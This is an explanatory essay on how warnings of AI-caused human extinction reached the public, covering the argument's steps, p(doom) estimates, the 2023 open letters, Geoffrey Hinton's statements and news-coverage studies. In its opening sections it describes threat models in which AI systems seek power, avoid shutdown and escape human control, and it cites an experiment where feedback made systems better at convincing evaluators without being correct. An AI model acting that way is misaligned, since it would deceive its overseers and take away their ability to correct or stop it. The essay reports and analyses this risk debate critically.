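# How warnings that AI could cause human extinction gained public attention, and whether that attention should be challenged

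## What the extinction warning says and what it means to challenge its visibility

Extinction warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements that AI may kill all or nearly all people. They are part of a wider concern with existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. For a long time, mostly philosophers and a small community of researchers took the idea seriously. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language). In 2023, prominent AI scientists signed open letters about the danger. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the press reported.

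Much of the argument since has been about whether the warnings are true, but people also argue about how much attention they deserve. Someone can hold a firm view on the attention while being quite unsure whether AI threatens anyone's life.

### The argument in steps

Speakers differ on the details, but the simplest version goes like this:

1. Companies build AI systems that outperform the best humans at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
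2. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them.
3. Those systems act to gain power and to avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal, and people lose control of them.
4. People never regain control, and humanity dies out or survives with no say in its own future.

Step 2 describes a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways alignment can fail. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they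 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither failure hurt anybody, and the warning depends on the further claim that similar failures in far more capable systems would hurt people.

The argument depends heavily on step 3. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that a system able to plan and to understand its situation would by default have reason to seek power, because power is useful for so many ends. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, he wrote, but a power-seeking system would also work against the cleanup crew. The argument does not require the system to be conscious. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities, including deception, purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

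Carlsmith's own version has six premises. One is that companies would have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Another is that a system that never seeks power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than one that does but still looks attractive enough to release. His argument does not depend on a sudden leap in ability or a single AI that takes over the world.

Other speakers rely more on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, attributes 14 chains of reasoning to 12 speakers who argue that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. Part of their reasoning is that most possible sets of goals have no place for humans, a large claim that deserves scrutiny. In another six chains, four speakers scarcely mention goals. They argue from the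 gap in intelligence alone that people cannot control or bargain with something that can predict and exploit them.

Those who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming powerful enough. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful systems may have goals that leave people alone. Or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper finds problems with all four: money and talent keep flowing into the field, a ban needs the whole world to agree, people and AI systems would compete for resources, and safety mechanisms would have to become more reliable as the systems grew stronger. It also tries to shift the burden of proof to sceptics by requiring them to explain how humanity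 survives. That seems contestable, because a critic who finds step 3 poorly supported does not obviously owe anyone a theory of survival.

The predicted outcome varies too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy, in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, as existential outcomes. They exclude a loss of political control to AI systems that still allow people a good deal of freedom in private life. Carlsmith's argument ends in permanent disempowerment, so someone could accept all six of his premises and still not believe that AI will kill everyone. An extinction warning in the strict sense therefore needs further argument.

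### One number for the whole argument

People often summarize their view of the risk as a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in online discussions among people interested in AI risk, apparently around 2009, and spread widely in 2023.

One way to reach such a number is to multiply. With six premises, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, the calculation is

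p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

for that particular route to catastrophe. Carlsmith arrived at about 5% by 2070 when he published his argument in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised this to more than 10%. The product is sensitive to small differences. Someone who gives every premise 60% ends up just under 5%, while someone who gives every premise 80% ends up at about 26%.

In Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model, doom requires all four survival routes to fail. If each has an even chance of failing given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is one in sixteen, or about 6%. To get the figure close to zero, an optimist has to be very confident in at least one route.

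Two people who quote a p(doom) may be answering different questions. "Doom" may or may not include outcomes in which humans survive but lose power. The estimate may cover ten years or a thousand, and it may or may not assume that somebody builds superintelligence. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. At least one headline reported the 50% as the chance of "doom".

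### The warning before ChatGPT

The idea is much older than chatbots. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen, though he did not campaign about it. He argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor, a process he called an "intelligence explosion".

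The warning reached a wider audience in 2014. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that such a system would be hard to control and could take over the world to achieve its goals. Famous people soon gave shorter versions of the warning. In August the entrepreneur Elon Musk speculated on Twitter that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared AI research to "summoning the demon" while speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* (2014) repeated his earlier remark.

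Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had used that October talk to warn "in no uncertain terms" of mankind's "biggest existential threat". CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, quotes him at greater length in its post *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. In that quotation, Musk begins with "If I had to guess" and says the biggest threat is "probably" AI. The shorter story omits these hedges but includes his call for regulation.

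In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, 2014). He was answering a question about the new software he used to speak. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", but the headline mentioned only Hawking's warning.

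Hawking and Musk both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute is a non-profit that works on existential risks, but the letter does not mention extinction. It emphasises the benefits of AI, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and asks for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". A longer document that accompanied the letter raises the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

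That mildness helped attract people who disagreed. Bostrom signed, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni thought that one-sided media attention to the risks was harming the field's reputation. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, wanted to find common ground between researchers like Etzioni and those who feared superintelligence. The complaint that the warnings get too much coverage therefore dates back to at least 2015, nearly eight years before ChatGPT.

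Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 30 years of articles in the New York Times. They found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worry about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, as had hopes for AI in healthcare and education. One newspaper cannot settle whether coverage was one-sided, but in the Times, Etzioni's complaint fits the growth in worry about losing control better than the overall tone.

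### Seen, remembered, believed, acted on

Fast and Horvitz studied what journalists printed, though they describe their subject as public perception. Readers may have skipped the articles or disagreed with them. A message's visibility consists of its coverage and audience size, and we can learn little from visibility alone about what people think.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Anna Berg, an engineer, leaves an AI company and posts online that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. Her post gets 100 million views. Even though some of these are repeat views or come from people who scrolled past, the post is extremely visible.

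A month later a polling firm asks an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and one person in a hundred mentions AI. The issue has low salience, meaning that few people think of it without a prompt. When the same firm asks directly whether people worry about AI, 60% say yes. Both results can be accurate, but a news story that reports only the 60% leaves a very different impression from one that reports both.

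Suppose the firm had also asked people, before and after the post, how likely they thought extinction was, and their answers barely changed. Most of those who agreed with Berg had agreed already. Her post would then have had little influence on belief, since influence means a change in belief, behaviour or policy that would not have happened without the message. It might still have influenced policy, for example if a senator's aide saw it and drafted a bill because of it. To show this, a researcher would need evidence that the aide would not have drafted the bill anyway, which is much harder to get than a view count.

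### Four stories about generative AI

Berg's message also competes with other accounts of what matters about AI. In October 2024 Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors published an article in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* about narratives of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. As the Hertie School, in *Anita Gohdes* (2024), summarised the work of Gohdes, one of its professors, and her colleagues, they identify four:

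- The existential risk narrative is the extinction warning and its near relatives: future AI may escape human control, with catastrophe or extinction as a possible result.
- The effective accelerationist narrative favours rapid development, on the grounds that AI will solve global problems and that its risks are minimal.
- The narrative of real, immediate societal risks puts deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access ahead of speculative long-term dangers.
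- The balanced risks narrative calls for governance that deals with existential and immediate risks together.

Gilardi and his co-authors found that news articles about AI surged in 2023 and that 46% of those on generative AI were negative. A negative article may be about deepfakes or electricity use, so the 46% does not measure how much of the coverage was about extinction.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of manifesto-style texts, identifies only three groups: existential risk proponents, accelerationists, and critical scholars who stress present harms rooted in inequality. Manifestos probably attract people with one main concern. The balanced position in Gilardi's scheme is a useful correction because it includes people who worry about both extinction and deepfakes.

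Gilardi and his co-authors warn that a dominant narrative can skew research and policy at the expense of less-publicised concerns. They also suggest that all four narratives may reflect commercial, political, social or normative interests. They mainly call for independent research into these effects, so their article is not proof that extinction warnings have already crowded out other concerns.

### Four ways to challenge a warning

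"Challenging" Berg's 100 million views could mean several things. A computer scientist might dispute the claim in an article arguing that companies can detect and switch off a dangerous system long before it gains any power. A reporter might investigate Berg herself and find that she worked on the company's billing software, never saw its most advanced models, and has a book coming out in the spring. Another might trace the money and organisation behind the post and learn that a foundation paid a publicity firm to push it to popular accounts. Or an editor might give the message less coverage by turning down a third interview with Berg because she has nothing new to report.

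These acts need different reasons. The foundation's payment helps explain why so many people saw the post, but it doesn't affect whether the post's argument is sound. If the computer scientist is right and Berg is wrong, that doesn't show that she is insincere or that anyone bought her opinion. A warning can also deserve publicity even if it is mistaken, because the public has an interest in knowing when engineers inside a company believe that their own product may kill everyone. And an editor could agree with everything in Berg's post and still decide that a third interview is a poor use of the front page.

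There are links, though, and they depend on what the audience is relying on. Berg's job history hardly matters if she sets out the four steps and asks readers to judge them. But if she asks readers to trust her because of what she saw inside the company, learning that she worked on billing directly affects whether they should believe her. Funding can matter in a similar way. When two hundred experts sign a statement, they appear to have made two hundred separate judgements. If one funder chose and paid most of them, their agreement is weaker evidence, but their arguments still need to be answered.

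Two familiar criticisms show how easily the reasons get mixed. According to the distraction argument, extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. If correct, this is a reason for less coverage, and it could be correct even if the danger were real. According to the sales-pitch argument, the warnings serve AI companies by advertising how powerful their products are. This gives reporters a reason to examine what an executive stands to gain, but it doesn't apply to a speaker who has nothing to sell. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that opinion pieces and news media have sometimes covered such arguments extensively, while academics have paid them much less attention.

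## Geoffrey Hinton and the open letters of 2023

Few of the famous people who warned about AI in 2014 were AI researchers, but researchers led the warnings in the spring of 2023. Between late March and the end of May, some of them signed an open letter calling for a halt to the largest AI projects, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

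### A request to stop for six months

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. GPT-4 had been released about a week earlier. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

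Their main complaint was that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit the results. The letter also listed policies for governments, including new regulators, liability for harm and oversight of very large computing facilities.

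The main text never mentions extinction. It comes closest in a series of questions about whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, and whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilization. Someone could sign over propaganda and jobs while finding the rest far-fetched. Some engineers who signed gave similar reasons, such as the many ways to abuse these systems and the lack of any review. The signature count is therefore a poor measure of how many people believed the extinction warning.

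The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Researchers like these gave the letter its scientific authority, but the press often focused on other signatories. Fortune (2023) led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, out of more than 1,100 names. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Readers who distrusted Musk could dismiss the letter without learning that Bengio had signed it.

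According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. The list eventually reached 31,810 names, which shows wide support for the letter but not that each signatory assessed the risk separately.

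### Fake names and unwilling sources

Problems with the list of signatories emerged almost immediately. Vice reported that impostors had signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist. In Pirate Wires' *“Ja Rule” “Signed” The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre of the institute confirmed that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake. Altman's was especially strange because it made him appear to be calling on his own company to stop work.

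The institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its release date and people had maliciously added names before the staff were ready. It held back new signatures while it checked them, and promised that all the names at the top of the list were genuine. That settles whether Bengio and Russell signed, but not whether the thousands of people listed further down did. The false names were embarrassing because the letter depended so heavily on who had signed it.

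A more serious criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The letter's first sentence states that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and a footnote lists twelve works, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of ever-larger language models. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In another part of the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four researchers supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks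 for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these recommendations.

They had good reason to object to the citation. Their paper supports the claim that large language models can harm people, but not the premise that such models have human-competitive intelligence, which they reject. The footnote made the field look more united than it was.

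Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run, which regulators could at least measure. It answered the complaint about present harms by saying that it was also worried about discrimination, misinformation and the effects on workers, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". That is a fair description of the policy list, but the pause itself would have left every existing product in use, as the institute made clear, and those products were the ones already causing harm. Whether the letter also drew attention away from such harms is a separate question.

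Other critics thought the request was too small or pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AI risk for many years, argued for an indefinite halt because solving alignment might take decades. Bill Gates did not think that asking one group to pause would solve the challenges.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had not signed the letter. He had worked at Google for about a decade and had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. Journalists often called him the "godfather of AI".

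Hinton had already discussed extinction in an interview that CBS published on 25 March. The interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed and put it "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent". He then added that it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say. News articles often repeated only "not inconceivable", so a post titled *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* supplied the missing context.

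At the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google. He told the BBC that he could "now just speak freely" about the possible dangers. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he wanted to discuss AI safety "without having to worry about how it interacts with Google's business", and that he could not do so while Google paid him. He had also "suddenly switched" his view on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close to doing so.

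Hinton's warning was hard to dismiss as self-interest, because he had given up a job and was publicly changing his mind about the technology that had made him famous. It also matters what he changed his mind about. He has rare expertise in how quickly neural networks improve, but whether highly capable systems would seek power, and whether people could stop them, depends on much else, including how companies and governments behave.

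The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* reported that Hinton had quit "over concerns about the risks the technology poses to humanity" and that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton himself said he left so that he could speak without considering his employer, a narrower reason than the protest this report suggests. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reported that Hinton ranked AI above climate change as a threat but admitted, "It's not at all clear what you should do".

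### One sentence and hundreds of names

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning. It said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree on it.

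Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) groups notable signatories by credential: writers of standard textbooks, three Turing Award winners, and the two most cited computer scientists. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after false signatures appeared on the March open letter.

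Nobody from OpenAI had signed the Pause letter. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word Statement hardly had more. He was not necessarily inconsistent in signing the Statement, because someone can agree that a danger exists and reject a particular remedy. But the Pause letter would have required his company to stop doing something, while the Statement did not commit him to anything. That made the Statement easy to sign, so the executives' signatures are weaker evidence of what they were willing to give up. Whether they had commercial motives is a separate question.

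In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety said it wanted to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A list of names serves this purpose very well, even without a supporting argument, because a professor who had kept quiet for fear of looking like a crank could now point to Hinton and Bengio.

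The press release claimed more than the Statement did. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had only agreed that the two belong on the same list of priorities. The release also described the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that many experts believe this, but the belief needs reasons, and the Statement gives none.

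The centre's headline was about scientists, but DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) put the executives first, and the New York Times headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders". This probably made the story more striking, but it also made the Statement look more like a corporate announcement than it was. Within days, other publications were suggesting that the companies wanted publicity or favourable regulation. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, responded to those who thought AI's current harms should come first by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "yes/and" and not "either/or".

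### What governments did next

Some reactions to the letters are easy to trace. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the Statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". When reporters asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it, she said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. The Statement prompted both remarks, but they didn't commit either government to anything.

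Within days of publication, the Future of Life Institute had claimed more for its own letter. It wrote that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had "leveraged our letter" to press governments on AI ethics. UNESCO already had the principles it was promoting, so the letter seems to have given it an occasion to promote them rather than a new policy. The institute also mentioned a request to the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. That request looks more like a second effort by one of the Pause letter's signatories than an effect of the letter, since it came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter.

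Governments took much bigger steps in the autumn. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test such models. The summit also led to the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chairs.

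The letters may not account for all this, although the dates fit. Britain had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, before Hinton left Google. On 24 May, six days before the Statement, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may also have alarmed ministers and scientists at the same time, prompting both the letters and the summit. Only officials' testimony or internal papers could show whether Britain would have held a different summit, or none, without the Statement.

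Some signatories later gained official roles. In June, Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the Pause letter, became chair of the British taskforce that later turned into the AI Safety Institute. Bengio had signed both letters before he took charge of the international report. Both men, however, had credentials that could have earned them those roles anyway.

### The pause that did not happen

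The leading companies did not adopt the six-month pause at the centre of the March letter, and no government imposed the moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported that by July Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, with the stated aims of understanding the universe and preventing human extinction. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute observed that companies had invested vast sums in infrastructure for training even larger models.

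An early version of the letter claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman denied this in April 2023 and said that the company would not begin for some time. So for at least part of the proposed six months, OpenAI was not training the model that people most expected the pause to stop. No evidence links that delay to the letter. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Futurism's *Steves Unite* pointed out that Musk's name was missing from the new letter about superintelligence that the institute published that autumn.

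### Where Hinton stands in 2026

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and his warnings have since become more urgent. Victoria Derbyshire interviewed him on the BBC programme Newsnight on 9 September 2026, a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She asked about the claim that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes his reply: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

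News outlets reported the caveat inconsistently. The News International printed it, but wrote in its summary that Hinton endorsed a probability of "over" 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported the 10% without the caveat. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) included the caveat but credited the original estimate to Coxon, although it came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

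According to the same Chinese account, Hinton also said in the interview that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less. This shorter timeline may matter more than the percentage. He had been quoting figures of around 10%, or 10% to 20%, since 2023, but a person's view can change a lot while the percentage barely moves, because a 10% chance within ten years is far worse than a 10% chance within fifty.

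He also says more about remedies than he did in 2023. A week after Newsnight, he addressed a briefing for US senators at the Capitol. In a podcast interview on 6 October, which 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarised in Chinese, he argued that companies should have to prove a frontier model safe before release, much as drug makers do. He thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. He did not expect AI development to stop, and thought AI was too valuable in medicine, science and education for people to refuse it.

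*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in another open letter on 13 October. The signatories want an international organisation that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures. This request is much more specific than the Statement of 2023, and a government could accept or reject it.

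By November he sounded more impatient. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want AI development slowed quickly. He told Kennedy there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind and that people were not putting nearly enough effort into preventing it. This is compatible with his October view, since development can be slowed without being ended.

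### What a famous name can prove

Kennedy asked her readers why they wouldn't listen to a man who had devoted his life to understanding how AI works. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips many AI companies depend on, had given one answer on a New York Times podcast in September. He said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the figure of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science". In the longer version in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he added that a number does not become scientific just because a scientist said it.

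Huang could be right even though Nvidia profits from AI, and he and Hinton disagree less about the number than they seem to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Hinton has told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton replied to Huang that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on.

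The comparison is effective, but it assumes that somebody had grounds for the 10%, which is what Huang disputes. Staying off a bus is also easy, whereas Hinton himself thinks that giving up AI would be a great sacrifice. And he told Newsnight that an estimate of only 1% would be silly, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. His claim that the probability is not zero and the harm would be irreversible is easier to defend. It is enough to justify precautions, but not to determine how much we should sacrifice for them.

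Huang's attack on Hinton's record is partly fair. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalled predicting in 2016 that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, but they still were. He has also erred in the other direction, expecting machines to take much longer to rival human intelligence. In October he pointed out that rogue AI agents that communicate with each other now existed, though people had recently dismissed the idea as science fiction. His record is a reason to doubt his dates, but it doesn't show that he always exaggerates the danger.

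Famous scientists also disagree about the warning. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Axios reported. Anyone who accepts the warning purely because of Hinton's prizes needs a reason to discount LeCun's. That leading researchers dispute the extinction warning is a good reason for journalists to cover it, but their disagreement doesn't establish whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

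Hinton offers an argument that people can judge without knowing who he is. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that AI systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them, and that they may work out intermediate goals that make them want to get rid of people. A critic can ask why a system would adopt such a goal, or why its developers would fail to notice, and Hinton's Nobel Prize doesn't help answer either question.

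## News coverage before and after ChatGPT

In June 2023, just after the Statement on extinction, TIME magazine's cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. The media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt opens her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* with that cover and recalls a press "flooded with doomsday scenarios". Many people also came to think that the media was preoccupied with AI extinction. That impression needs checking against a count of the coverage, because people remember a striking cover more easily than a report about hospital software.

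### How to count news

Researchers can study news coverage with a content analysis. They choose outlets, a period and search terms, and collect the matching articles. Then they define categories and code the articles, meaning a person or a program assigns each one to a category. To check the coding, two people can code the same articles independently and compare their answers, or the researchers can compare a program's answers with a person's.

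Each step in measuring news coverage can distort the result. A search for "AI" also finds stories about Air India. Paywalled articles are often missing from the sample, and broad categories raise the count. Most studies also count a magazine cover and a short item on an inside page as one article each.

It matters a lot whether a study reports a number of articles or a share of them:

number of extinction articles = number of AI articles × share that discuss extinction

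If AI coverage grows sixfold and the share about extinction stays the same, readers see six times as many extinction stories, even though journalists who write about AI are no more interested in extinction than before. The number of stories on a topic can also rise while their share falls. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news reports of harm from AI, such incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A rise in the number is enough to make readers feel bombarded, but showing that journalists became preoccupied with extinction would also require a rise in the share.

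### Six months either side of the launch

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, with ChatGPT's release in the middle.

Their method, frame semantics, describes the kind of situation, or frame, that a word brings to mind and who or what plays each role in it. The word "warning", for example, implies a speaker and a topic. In a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and using the images is the topic. A program labelled 49,120 sentences this way, and the researchers picked out the frames related to danger, such as warnings, risky situations, weapons and theft.

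| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Share with a danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | 15 | 100 |
| Share mentioning it | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

These figures imply that AI articles with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mostly because AI coverage as a whole grew. Mentions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, grew only as fast as the rest of AI coverage.

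Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. In the rest, AI had some other role, such as helping to catch a criminal. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to more mentions of specific abuses, such as fraud, and of "AI risks" with no particular harm named. Mentions of these unspecified risks roughly doubled, to almost 30% of the danger-related sentences.

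Some of those vague threats may have been extinction warnings. The flat share for artificial general intelligence doesn't rule this out, because journalists can report such warnings without using the term, and the one-sentence Statement itself doesn't use it. The sample also ends a day after the Statement appeared, so it includes the weeks after the Pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the coverage the Statement prompted. The study is good evidence that news about AI became more alarming, but much weaker evidence about extinction warnings.

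### Short-term and long-term risk in Sweden

A Swedish study addresses the question more directly because its coders separated the two kinds of worry. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three researchers, from economics, computer science and political science, each read a share of these.

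They coded a piece as short-term risk if its core argument concerned a concrete, current problem, such as racial bias in police facial recognition. Long-term risk covered hypothetical scenarios or existential threats. One piece in this group accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

The coders found 31 pieces about short-term risk, 11 about long-term risk and 32 whose core argument did not involve risk. Pieces about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT, but those about short-term risk increased much more. This does not fit well with the paper's introduction, which repeats the claim that much media attention since the Pause letter has gone to long-term risk and fears of extinction.

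The sample is small enough for one writer to affect the results, since a single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. One of the coders, Moa Johansson, had also taken a side in the debate by co-writing a February 2023 opinion piece whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The paper discloses this, and a colleague coded that piece. Opinion pages also depend on what outsiders submit and what editors accept, so the results may not apply to news reporting.

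### Risks by country and political leaning

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a far larger study. The researchers looked for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Paywalls and dead links made most of them inaccessible, but the researchers retrieved 31,252. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of these and sorted the effects into seven categories. The model scored 0.90 on a test set of 300 effects that people had coded, where 1 would be a perfect match.

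Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common category in South Africa, where they appeared in 44.6% of the articles reporting negative effects, and in the United States, at 37.3%. In the other four countries, the most common category was malicious use, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", whose shares were highest in the United States and Israel, at about 20% and 21%. That category also includes unreliable chatbots, so these figures don't measure coverage of extinction alone.

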